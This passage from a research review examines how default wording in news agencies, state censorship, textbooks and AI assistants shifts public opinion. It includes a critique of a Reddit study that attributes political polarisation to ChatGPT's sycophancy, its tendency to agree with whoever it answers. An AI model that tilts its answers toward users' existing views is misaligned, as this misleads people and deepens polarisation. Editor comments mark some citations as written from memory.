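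The parallel trends assumption would fail if AP-reliant counties were already becoming friendlier to immigrants. Djourelova found no sign of this in the surveys of 2010 to 2012, and the effect on the index remained when the analysis allowed each county its own steady trend. Reliance on the AP did not predict changes in opinion on nine other subjects, including abortion, gay marriage and taxes, as it might have if those counties had been moving left in general. It also had no effect on voting.

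A further check used Reuters, another large news agency, which did not change its language on immigration until 2014, and then less abruptly. Counties whose newspapers relied on Reuters showed no similar change in opinion, so the cause is unlikely to be something that affects all places where newspapers buy news from agencies. With these checks, the study is the best available evidence that a supplier's choice of words can shift opinion in whole communities.

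Djourelova's estimate of how much the wording itself matters is less secure. Support for border security was higher in counties where newspapers used "illegal immigrant" more often, but newspapers may write as their readers talk. This correlation disappeared when Djourelova looked at changes within counties over time. Djourelova then used newspapers' reliance on the AP as an instrument to isolate the changes in wording that resulted from the ban, and estimated that each one-point fall in the share of articles using the term reduced support for border security by about 0.45 points.

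However, the AP also supplies broadcasters. If television and radio stations in AP-reliant counties changed their wording too, some of the effect attributed to newspapers came from broadcasters. The 0.45 would then be too high, but this would not affect the evidence that the AP's decision as a whole moved opinion.

### Changing a word or leaving out a fact

Replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants" changes the tone but keeps the information, while replacing it with "immigrants" also removes the reference to legal status. The AP mostly made the second change, so the study can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of leaving out information.

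Survey experiments suggest that leaving out immigrants' legal status has more effect than changing the word for it. Djourelova converted the results of several experiments into rough persuasion rates. In a study by Rucker and colleagues, replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants" gave a rate of about 14%, while replacing it with plain "immigrants" gave 44%. Two other teams found no effect from swapping one label for another. One of them, Merolla and colleagues, did find a large effect, about 51%, from describing the same policy as an "opportunity to become citizen" rather than an "amnesty".

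If this pattern holds for AI answers, an auditor who checks only an assistant's vocabulary could miss the more influential part of its framing. An assistant that always said "undocumented" might change opinions less than one that used neutral terms but rarely mentioned legal status.

### Effects that spread beyond the county

Firsin (2026) found in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* that, after the AP's decision, attitudes to immigrants also improved in areas with many Facebook connections to the most affected counties. People whose views had changed probably influenced their friends elsewhere.

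Because of spillovers like these, the comparison between counties understates the total effect. The comparison also misses anything that moved opinion equally in all counties. If national television had copied the AP's wording and shifted opinion by one point everywhere, the gap between AP-reliant counties and the rest would have stayed the same. Difference-in-differences can show that a default changed opinion more in some places than in others, but showing how much it changed opinion nationally requires further assumptions.

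### Randomising the week instead of the person

An experiment can include national spillovers by turning a change on and off for everyone on randomly chosen dates. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this with real news stories in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, and small groups of them agreed to publish articles on the same subject, such as immigration or jobs, at the same time. The researchers paired up weeks, randomly chose one week in each pair for publication, and compared the national discussion on Twitter in the two weeks.

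The articles led to about 13,166 additional posts on the broad policy area over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume. Spread over seven days, that is about 9% more discussion than usual. The effect was similar across groups of people. Because the researchers measured the whole national conversation, they also counted posts by people who had never read the articles and were replying to someone who had.

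This is unusually strong evidence that a few outlets acting together can affect what a country talks about. But most of it concerns agenda-setting rather than framing, and people can post more about a subject without changing their views on it. The design also works best for effects that appear and fade quickly. If an article published in one week still influenced people in the next, the two weeks would look more alike and the measured effect would shrink. Four years of steady new wording, as in the AP's case, would be very hard to study this way.

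### What goes wrong when everyone gets the change at once

In June 2009, MTV, a cable channel aimed at young people, began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about the difficulties of teenage mothers. American teenage births were falling fast at the time, and Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, asked whether the show was partly responsible. Because it had started everywhere on the same day, they compared television markets where young people had already watched a lot of MTV with markets where they had watched less, using earlier MTV viewing as an instrument for watching the show. Births fell more in the high-MTV markets, and they concluded that the show had reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the following 18 months.

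Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner challenged this in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. Places where teenagers watch a lot of MTV differ from other places in many ways, and any of those differences could make births fall faster. When the critics allowed trends in births to vary with a market's ethnic composition or its unemployment rate before the show, the effect disappeared. They also extended the data back and found a similar "effect" years before the show existed. Both results suggest that the parallel trends assumption was false.

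In their reply, Kearney and Levine said that the trends had been parallel from 2005 to 2010, the period they studied, and that a false result in one earlier period did not rule out a real break when the show began. They also argued that their findings held up under almost all the alternative methods the critics had tried.

The show may well have reduced births, but the critique leaves the original estimate in serious doubt. The country had just been through a severe recession, which could easily have affected births more in some markets than in others. Because the show started nationwide on a single date, the data can't cleanly separate its effect from that of anything else that began to affect high-MTV markets around the same time. Fox News was easier to study because it arrived in neighbouring towns in different years. The AP's change also had a single national date, but Djourelova could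 confirm that the wording had changed in the expected newspapers and compare the AP with Reuters.

### How far the methods carry over to assistants

Like the AP, an AI developer supplies text that reaches people through other companies' products. Many of these products are built on a small number of models, so a change in one model can alter the answers in many apps and websites whose users may not know where the text comes from. Researchers could measure how much each region relied on a given model before an update, as Djourelova did for newspapers and the AP. They could also check that opinion did not move on subjects where the answers stayed the same, and use an unchanged rival assistant as a comparison, as Djourelova did with Reuters.

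The timing is less helpful because developers usually release an update to a whole country within days. A study would therefore have to compare places where people already used the assistant a lot with places where they used it little, as Kearney and Levine had to do with television. Heavy users of AI tend to be younger and better educated, and opinion in a university town may be changing for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Weighting regions by their exposure to an update cannot fix this on its own.

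An update also changes many things at once. The AP dropped one term and left the rest of its immigration coverage much the same, so Djourelova could link that change in wording to opinion on immigration. A new model may answer questions about immigration, taxes and policing differently, make fewer mistakes, and write more convincingly. Even a reliable estimate of the update's effect on opinion would not show that the change in framing caused it.

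Personalised answers make exposure harder to measure. Everyone who bought the same edition of a newspaper saw the same words, so a county's circulation figures were a reasonable guide to what its readers had seen. Two neighbours who ask ChatGPT about immigration may get answers with different emphases, so a county's usage figures would be a less reliable guide to what its residents had seen.

The lack of a public record of assistants' answers is probably the most serious obstacle. Djourelova could search years of AP articles and local newspapers to establish when the wording changed, which outlets copied it and what else stayed the same. To repeat the study with an assistant, researchers would have to record its answers to a wide range of questions before an update, without knowing when the update would come or which subjects it would affect.

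<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: no pages were supplied for King, Schneer and White (2017) or for the papers on "16 and Pregnant" (Kearney and Levine; Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner; the reply). What is said about them comes from memory and needs checking. -->

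## Research on state censorship and propaganda

Unlike the AP, which changed a single term, a government that controls schools, broadcasters and internet access can decide for decades what most people read and hear about many subjects. Research on censorship and propaganda therefore comes closer than any experiment with an app to showing how a large and lasting default affects people's beliefs. Some of the best research comes from China, where two economists gave students a way around the censors and followed them for a year and a half.

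### Free access to the uncensored internet

The Chinese government's Great Firewall blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites. People in China can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their internet connection through another country. When the experiment began in 2015, VPNs cost at most $25 a month and no Chinese law explicitly regulated them, but only about 3% of the country's internet users regularly paid for one.

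Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already used a tool for bypassing internet censorship and gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable one. The provider's server recorded which foreign websites these students visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on the students' memory.

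A random two-thirds of the students were also encouraged to read foreign news during the first four months. For two months, they received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and pointed out that these often reported sensitive events differently from Chinese media. They then received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that they could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Some students without the free subscription got the same newsletters and quizzes, although they couldn't open the sites. Their later answers barely differed from those of others without access, so the encouragement did not change opinions merely by revealing what the researchers found interesting.

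According to a 2018 draft by Chen and Yang, only 55% of the students who received access alone ever activated it. Those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites, and fewer than 5% of the regular users visited them more than twice a week. The students who never activated their access hadn't simply overlooked the offer. When the researchers gave other students a free account with a Chinese video service, announced in the same way, 86% activated it within a week.

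Encouragement raised the activation rate by 14 percentage points. The newsletters had little effect on reading, but once the paid quizzes began, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. They kept reading after the payments stopped. They spent 157% more time on the site than usual in the week when the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of politicians and others, became public. When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew them.

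### Why so few students looked

Chen and Yang think students mostly underestimated what they were missing. Fear of the government does not seem to have been the main obstacle to reading foreign news, since a few dollars were enough to overcome it. Before the experiment, Chen and Yang asked students how much more they would learn from a foreign report on a story they had already read about in the Chinese press. Students who already used a VPN expected to learn more than the others. Encouraged students raised their estimates after some months of reading, while the control group's stayed low. Habit could also explain why the encouraged students kept reading, and the experiment can't fully separate habit from a change in beliefs about the value of foreign news.

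In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look". The experiment suggests that this is not enough, because the newsletters told students exactly where to look and few responded. The newsletters may still have helped the quizzes work, since every encouraged student received them first.

The distinction between access and exposure matters just as much for AI assistants. Anyone can ask a chatbot for the other side's best arguments, or put the same question to a rival product. How much these options weaken the effect of a default framing depends on how many people use them, which has to be measured. A user who thinks the first answer is complete has little reason to look for another, as the Beijing students had little reason to read about a story twice.

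### What reading foreign news changed

The students who had both access and encouragement learned about recent events that Chinese media had not reported. In the final survey, which 1,372 participants completed, they correctly answered 0.9 more of the seven questions about such events. They did no better or worse than others on events that Chinese media had covered. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that they were also 42.4% more likely to know of protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. They were not just claiming to know more, because almost nobody in any group said they had heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", a protest the researchers had invented.

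The students who read foreign news also changed their opinions. Their trust in the central government was 21.3% lower than that of students who had not read it, and they rated the government's economic and political performance 1.25 and 1.31 points lower on a ten-point scale. When offered money for an accurate forecast, they predicted that China's economy would grow by 5.9% in 2017, about 0.9 percentage points less than the other students predicted. The share planning to apply to a foreign graduate school was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21.1% among the other students. But they were no more likely to report joining protests or voting in local elections.

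To combine these outcomes, the researchers ranked the students from least to most affected by uncensored news. The median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to about the 55th. The researchers also calculated persuasion rates, and in the 2018 draft the median across outcomes was 44.8%, far above the 3% to 8% that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated for Fox News. The gap is plausible because Americans who started watching Fox News already had other sources, while much of what these students read was new to them. The student rates are also based on survey answers, whereas the Fox News rates are based on votes.

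The Beijing students had grown up with a censored internet, and their views still changed once they regularly read something else. So the effects of a default can be reversible even after people have lived with it for most of their lives, at least among students. The social media experiments had left this open, because switching off X's algorithm did not move opinions back, possibly because years with one default had fixed people's views permanently.

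The experiment also shows how easily a null result can mislead. If Chen and Yang had offered access without encouragement, they would have found that lifting censorship changed almost nothing. Someone could have concluded that censorship had never affected students' beliefs, when the students had hardly seen any uncensored information.

### Whether students answered honestly

People in an authoritarian country may hide critical opinions from researchers. If reading foreign news made students more willing to admit such opinions, some of the measured change could reflect that willingness rather than a change in what they believed.

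At the start of their study, Chen and Yang used a list experiment to check whether students were hiding distrust of the government. Half of the students saw four harmless statements plus "I completely trust the central government of China" and reported only how many of the five they agreed with. The other half reported how many of the four harmless statements they agreed with, then answered the question about trust directly. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of students who agreed with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's answer. By this method, 69.7% did not completely trust the government, compared with 68.9% who said so directly.

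The two figures are so close that fear probably had little effect on answers to that question. But the test covered only one statement and took place before the students had read any foreign news. It provides little evidence about opinions that are more dangerous to express, such as support for ending one-party rule.

### How news spread between roommates

Students in Beijing usually live four to a room, which let Chen and Yang measure whether news spread between roommates. They assigned treatments individually, so some students without access happened to live with at least one student who had both access and encouragement, while others lived with none. If news spread, students without access should have known more when they lived with somebody who read it.

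Students who read foreign news passed some of it on to their roommates. Among students who had neither read foreign news nor lived with anyone in the treated group, 56% could answer a question about the Panama Papers, compared with 78% of those with one treated roommate, an unusually large difference. The researchers used 11 quiz questions to estimate how often an informed student passed a piece of news to a roommate, allowing for the chance that the roommate had learned it independently. According to SCCEI, having a roommate who read foreign news and knew about an event made a student 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer correctly.

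That is a modest rate for people who share a bedroom, but the chance of hearing a story rises with each informed roommate. If three informed roommates each had an independent 12.7% chance of passing on a story, about a third of students who would otherwise have missed it would hear it. The results for outcomes other than knowledge were mixed, so the experiment is much better evidence that facts spread than that attitudes do.

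The measurement also has a weakness, because chance decided which participants got access but not how many people in each room joined the study. A student whose three roommates all signed up was more likely to have a treated roommate than one whose roommates all ignored the invitation, and students in sociable or politically curious rooms may have signed up together. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the share of people they treat in each group.

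Chen and Yang then used their estimates to simulate the effect of giving every student at these universities the same treatment. They combined the share of students who would read foreign news, the amount readers would learn, and the rate at which roommates would pass it on. Free access for everyone would raise the share who could answer the Panama Papers question by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement would raise it by another 30 points, to 98%, and about half of the increase would come from students learning from their roommates.

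This is one of the few attempts to extrapolate from a randomised experiment to a whole population, and it shows why a low rate of transmission can still matter a great deal. But the 98% applies to knowledge of one famous scandal, for which both learning and transmission were high. The simulation also assumes that nothing else would change. Students might talk more openly once everyone was reading the same news, which would increase the effect, or the government might shut down the tools, which would end it.

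### When the alternative helps the regime

Reading the foreign press made Beijing students more critical of their government, but *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) found that watching West German television during the Cold War made East Germans less critical of theirs. Many scholars had believed that Western broadcasts helped to bring down communism.

West German television signals reached most of East Germany, but hills and distance kept them out of most of the Dresden district in the southeast. Since people in Dresden had not chosen to go without these channels, the researchers could use reception as an instrument for watching, much as Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers for Fox News. Their data came from a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, by an East German research institute between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before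 the Berlin Wall fell.

East Germans who watched West German television were happier with their lives and more supportive of their government. Kern and Hainmueller think this was because they watched it mainly for entertainment, which made life more bearable in a country with few restaurants, cinemas and clubs. Regional patterns in applications to leave the country fit this explanation. Alternatively, reports about crime and unemployment may have put viewers off capitalism.

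To protect people who gave critical answers, the survey's organisers handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn. Some people may still have hidden their views, but this would bias the estimate only if viewers and non-viewers did so to different degrees. A greater concern is that the comparison depends heavily on one district. If people in Dresden were unhappier for some reason other than television, it would look as if television had made everyone else more content. People in Dresden may also have resented missing programmes that the rest of the country could watch, in which case the result would partly measure the effect of being left out.

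Later work on the 1989 protests suggests that West German television did not have a large political effect in either direction. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that it played an important role in mobilising the protests.

The contrast with Beijing probably has a lot to do with what people chose to look at. Chen and Yang paid students to read political news, while East Germans could watch whatever they liked. Students given access without encouragement also used it mostly for things other than news, such as Google and YouTube. An outside source can therefore leave a political default unchanged, or even make people happier with that default, when they use the source mainly for something other than politics. Similarly, someone who uses a second AI assistant only to plan holidays won't learn how it describes a political event such as a strike.

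### Comparing two official versions

Most research on censorship compares a state's version of events with a foreign one. Comparing China's high-school politics textbooks before and after their reform is more relevant to default framing, because the same government wrote both versions.

The new textbooks put more emphasis on the rule of law, on China's own form of democracy and on the drawbacks of unrestrained markets. The government introduced them in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010, and only for students starting high school. Within a province, students who entered one year apart could therefore spend three years with different books and take different university entrance exams.

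Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, they found that attitudes shifted with the first group of students who used new textbooks, and almost no sign that attitudes were changing before then.

Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, thought bribery was less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, so the books had not just made students more trusting overall.

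The reform achieved only some of the government's aims. It had no clear effect on national identity or on attitudes to ethnic minorities, and support for protecting the environment fell slightly, contrary to the government's aim. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds than other students, but were about as politically active.

Three years of compulsory study therefore produced shifts about as large as the 0.14 SD gap that Shu and colleagues found after people read short AI summaries. The similarity doesn't show that a few minutes with an AI is as powerful as a school curriculum, because the strike experiment measured opinions immediately, while the students had finished school up to several years earlier and had met many other influences since. But the curriculum result suggests that even a default nobody can avoid may move broad political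 attitudes by only a fraction of a standard deviation.

In *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*, Pan, Shao and Xu (2022) showed people in China state television news segments on issues where the government had substantially changed its position. The segments framed the same issue in different ways. Viewers moved closer to the government's position whatever their earlier leanings, and the effect was still present up to 48 hours later. This is good evidence that official framing can persuade people, but 48 hours is too short to show whether the change lasts.

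### Knowing that a source is filtered

People who know that a source is biased could try to allow for it. Chinese students know that the Communist Party approves their textbooks, and more than 99% of the participants in Beijing knew that the government censors the internet. If knowing this were enough to correct for the bias, neither the textbooks nor the foreign news should have changed average opinion much.

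A student who knows that censors remove bad news can assume that the economy is doing somewhat worse than the papers suggest. If students made this correction accurately, reading the missing news would make some of them more pessimistic and others more optimistic, depending on whether it was worse or better than they had assumed, but their average economic forecast would stay about the same. Instead, the average fell, and Chen and Yang conclude that students cannot fully correct for censorship. They also cite laboratory research in which people formed biased beliefs because they neglected missing information.

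However, average opinion could also have moved because students trusted the *New York Times* too much, and their forecasts give some support to this explanation. Students who had read foreign news predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points below the control group's prediction. It ended the year at 3,307, much closer to the control group's prediction. The foreign-news readers' forecasts for the American economy also became less accurate. One year's results are a poor test of judgement, but they show that moving away from the censored default did not always make students' beliefs more accurate.

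The evidence on knowledge is stronger. A student may know about censorship and still be unable to work out that the Panama Papers exist. General suspicion can make people doubt what they read, but it can't supply an omitted fact. This may be why a general notice that AI systems can be biased didn't protect people from persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Users of an assistant are in a harder position than the students, who at least knew whose interests the censors served.

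Textbook readers might also have given the answers they had learned for their exams without believing them. Cantoni and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for personal opinions in a form that no exam had used. The answers varied widely, and 65% of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. Students who disliked taking risks, and so had more reason to give safe answers, showed about the same effects as others. Rehearsed answers therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, though they may explain some of it.

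### When people notice the control

On 29 September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. So the block stopped nearly half of them from posting, but the rest must have found a way around the firewall. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China.

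A VPN gives its user access to every blocked site, not only the one they want. Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose more than sixfold on the day of the block, and blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages received about 160,000 extra views. Some pages dealt with the Hong Kong protests, but others covered older subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, which suggests many of the readers were new to the uncensored internet.

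Curiosity about Hong Kong does not explain the rise in Twitter sign-ups well, because the protests had begun three days earlier without producing one and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong itself. Most of the new users wanted to keep a habit and were not angry about censorship. Nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, and they came across political information by accident. The Open Technology Fund points out that these people could have used a VPN all along but did so only when they lost something they were used to. A crisis can have a similar effect without any new block. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) reported this of the pandemic in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*.

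Censorship sometimes backfires. When some of the Beijing students noticed in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, they spent significantly more time reading it. PoliSciData's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability* describes research on East Germany in 1989, when large numbers of people were leaving the country. The research compared state television's weekly approval surveys with the contents of West German news, and found that censoring the crisis increased public disapproval. Many viewers could see on West German channels what state television had left out.

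The Instagram block still cut the number of users by almost half, and people in China found VPNs harder to use in the following months, so these findings do not show that visible control usually fails. The data recorded what people downloaded and viewed, not whether their beliefs changed. Visible control seems to backfire only when people notice a sudden loss, care about it and have a practical alternative.

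A default framing rarely meets these conditions. When an assistant refuses to discuss abortion, the user knows at once and can try another product, but a user whose answer leaves the most inconvenient fact until the end isn't aware of having lost anything. Refusals are therefore more likely than slanted answers to send people to other sources, even though a slanted answer may do more to change what they believe.

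### How a government differs from an AI developer

Unlike AI companies, governments can compel people to study political material. A Chinese student cannot choose a different politics textbook and has to learn the official one well enough to pass an exam. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can stop using it, and most people seldom ask it about politics. For this reason alone, a compulsory curriculum is likely to affect beliefs more than an assistant's default framing does.

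A government can also control many channels at once. A student in Beijing hears the same account at school and on the evening news, and censors delete social media posts that contradict it. In a country with a free press, an assistant's default framing competes with other sources, even when the assistant repeats state-media text from its training data.

The state's control of many channels also makes the spillover estimates hard to apply to AI assistants. Students in Beijing had to pass on sensitive news mostly by word of mouth, and some may have thought this risky. Users of an assistant can paste an answer into a group chat in seconds, which could make it spread further. But few people spend as much of their day together as four students sharing a dormitory room, so the rate of 12.7 percentage points could be too low or too high for other settings.

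Another problem is that nearly all of this evidence comes from young people. Chen and Yang note that elite students are curious and good with technology, which could make them respond more strongly than other Chinese citizens, but also tend to be better informed and to benefit more from the existing system, which could make them respond less. Within their sample, the effects were larger among students who had known less at the start and those from poorer families. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed only students at Peking University, and just 18.6% of those invited responded. They later gave a paper version to students who had ignored the first survey, and the effects had the same direction as before in 8 of 12 groups of questions. That is fairly reassuring about other students at the university, but it is not evidence about people such as a 50-year-old factory worker who left school before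 the reform.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: (1) No page was supplied for Pan, Shao and Xu (2022); what is said about it comes from memory and needs checking. (2) The figures on the Instagram block come from Hobbs and Roberts (2018), whose page was marked "never named", so the text gives them without attribution; please decide whether to credit the authors. (3) The full published text of Chen and Yang (2019) was not available. Figures found only in the 2018 draft (including the persuasion rate, the simulation and the Panama Papers shares) should be checked against it. -->

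## Changes in public expression after AI releases and updates

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. If assistants' default framings were changing what populations believe, the effect might now be visible outside experiments. Researchers have mostly looked for it in what people write and say, because archives of online discussion and recorded speech begin well before the launch.

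### Political comments on Reddit

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people from the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch, and from the same months a year earlier. They used the earlier year as the control in a difference-in-differences comparison meant to remove seasonal changes.

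They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party had used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counted as liberal, for example, and "gas prices" as conservative. They then classified people as liberal, neutral or conservative by the average score of their comments from June to November 2021.

Relative to the year before, liberals' comments moved 0.0030 to the left after the launch and conservatives' comments moved 0.0026 to the right. Both shifts were less than a tenth of the scores' standard deviation, which was 0.035. Wang and colleagues call them substantial because a shift of this size would move a comment from the middle of its group into the most extreme 30%. That comparison makes the shifts sound larger than they are, because at least half of all comments scored exactly zero, so even a tiny movement away from zero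 overtakes many of them.

The phrase counts are also a crude measure of political leaning. A liberal who complains about gas prices gets a conservative score. The scores were positively related to those of all seven machine-learning classifiers the researchers tested them against, but the closest match explained only 0.1% of the variation.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the person they are talking to. In their account, people used ChatGPT to help write replies, and it adopted the position of the post they were answering. Because people on social media mostly talk to their own side, this would make both sides more extreme.

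### A shift that comes from the control year

A difference-in-differences estimate can come from a change in either the affected group or the comparison group. The table gives the same people's average scores in each period, calculated from the study's published coefficients, with autumn 2021 set to zero. Positive numbers are further to the right.

| Period | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
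| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

In the winter of ChatGPT's launch, liberals moved left by 0.0001 and conservatives moved left, towards the centre, by 0.0003. Both groups had moved much further a year earlier, by 0.0029 towards the centre. Wang and colleagues say that they found a change relative to that earlier year, not an absolute one. Their result therefore depends on why people's language became more moderate in the earlier winter, before ChatGPT existed.

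A likely reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers classified people partly by what they posted in autumn 2021, which was also the "before" period of the control year. Someone who posted three comments that autumn and happened to mention gun violence in one could be classified as liberal. That winter they probably wrote about something else, so their average drifted back towards zero without any change in their politics. This drift was already over in the launch year, because that year's "before" and "after" periods both came long after the classification.

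The study's falsification tests, which repeat the analysis with false launch dates, fit this explanation well. If the explanation is right, people should look most partisan during the classification period and less partisan before and after it. One test moved the launch back a year. Neither group moved by more than 0.0003 between autumn and winter of 2020–21, before the classification period, but both moved about 0.003 towards the centre in 2021–22.

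Another test set the launch date six months earlier, which put the dividing line in the control year at 30 May 2021, two days before the classification period began. After that date, liberals' comments became 0.0033 more liberal and conservatives' comments became 0.0018 more conservative. After the same date in 2022, neither group's comments shifted by more than 0.0003. A third test used the November 2022 midterm election. Both of its control periods fell inside the classification period, so regression to the mean should have had little effect, and the estimates were small.

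The results for different kinds of users support the same conclusion. The estimated effect was about four times as large among people who seldom posted as among the most active tenth, and roughly twenty times as large among the most extreme third of each camp as among the most moderate third. Wang and colleagues think that infrequent posters relied more on ChatGPT. However, an average based on only a few comments is also more likely to be extreme by chance, and the most extreme averages have the most room to move back toward the middle. Among both the infrequent posters and the most extreme users, scores again hardly changed in the launch year.

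This reading is an inference from the published tables. Wang and colleagues take the reversed results of the first two tests as evidence that the forum was not already polarising. Some event could have moderated people's language in the winter of 2021–22, but that would not explain why both camps had moved outwards in June 2021. A simple check would be to classify people only by their comments from June to August 2021, which are not used in either year of the main comparison. If the effect remained, regression to the mean would be a much less likely cause.

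### Who wrote the comments

Even a sound estimate would not have shown how much of the text people wrote themselves. To find AI-assisted comments, Wang and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019, long before ChatGPT. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human-written, although nine of the twelve months of data came before ChatGPT's launch. The researchers therefore chose to label the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, so that figure is not a measurement of AI use.

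Those comments moved further towards the position of the post they answered, which is the main evidence for sycophancy. But they were also longer, and longer replies can repeat more of the post's phrases. A reply that disputes a claim about gun violence will probably contain the words "gun violence", so researchers who count phrases can mistake staying on the subject for agreement.

AI-written comments were probably too rare in those months to have moved the average much by themselves. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) notes that ChatGPT was not yet widely used in the first six months. It estimates that even in 2024–25, machine-like posting had grown only about two to three percentage points more in the communities of interest than in comparison communities. If 3% of comments on r/politics had been AI-written in the winter of the launch, each would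 have had to be 0.1 points (almost three standard deviations) more partisan than the comment it replaced to move the average by 0.003.

One of the Reddit findings does not depend on the control year, because nearly all of the change occurred in the launch year. Comments became slightly less hostile after the launch, by about 0.03 SD. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more civil, since the comments they classed as human also improved. The end of the midterm campaign is at least as plausible a cause, because the campaign filled most of the period before the launch and the control year had no such election.

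Wang and colleagues state that their data concern what people posted and cannot show that anyone's beliefs changed. Someone who uses ChatGPT to sharpen a comment may hold the same view as before. Online surveys have the same problem, since people can also use AI to answer them.

### The variety of users' messages

If everyone consults the same few assistants, people's ideas might become more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this happens through a feedback loop in which people learn from models and developers then train new models on what those people write.

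They begin with a mathematical model in which many people and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. At each step, everyone makes a noisy observation of their own. The AI combines what all the people believe and announces the result, and they adjust their beliefs towards it. They treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same observations twice. Whether this matters depends on a simple condition:

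(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, the group finds the right answer, but if it is above 1, the double counting grows at every step and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are only slightly above 0.1.

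The condition looks easy to meet, but the model leaves out much that would weaken the loop. The people in it never talk to each other or check facts, and the AI learns only from them. Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people who repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their views. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics, but language models instructed to trust an authority may be much easier to lead than people.

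The researchers looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

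The researchers could study three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden bend in a trend, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend in variety bent downwards at all three switches. Other measures mostly showed the same change, though results were mixed for the last update to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over the year, the variety of moral and political concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, which is hard to reconcile with a general narrowing of ideas.

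The bends might have appeared because the mix of users changed after an update. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after. All six estimates showed a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. A new version can also be better or worse at particular tasks, so people may start using it for different tasks on the day it arrives.

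The measure is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about belief. It captures which subjects people raise, so it can't distinguish between two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate. Opinions could become uniform while the variety of concepts stayed the same, or the variety could fall because more people were asking about one famous trial. The study is best seen as early evidence that updates change what people write to an assistant.

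### Words that spread into speech

The most convincing traces of AI in public expression are single words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did, and the word soon became more common in scientific writing. That could just mean scientists were pasting in ChatGPT's text. To rule out pasting, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since extended the study to podcasts published up to April 2026.

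Researchers had OpenAI's models polish thousands of human-written texts and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions. They then transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted, based on features such as hesitations and repetitions. They compared each word's use with that of a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's launch.

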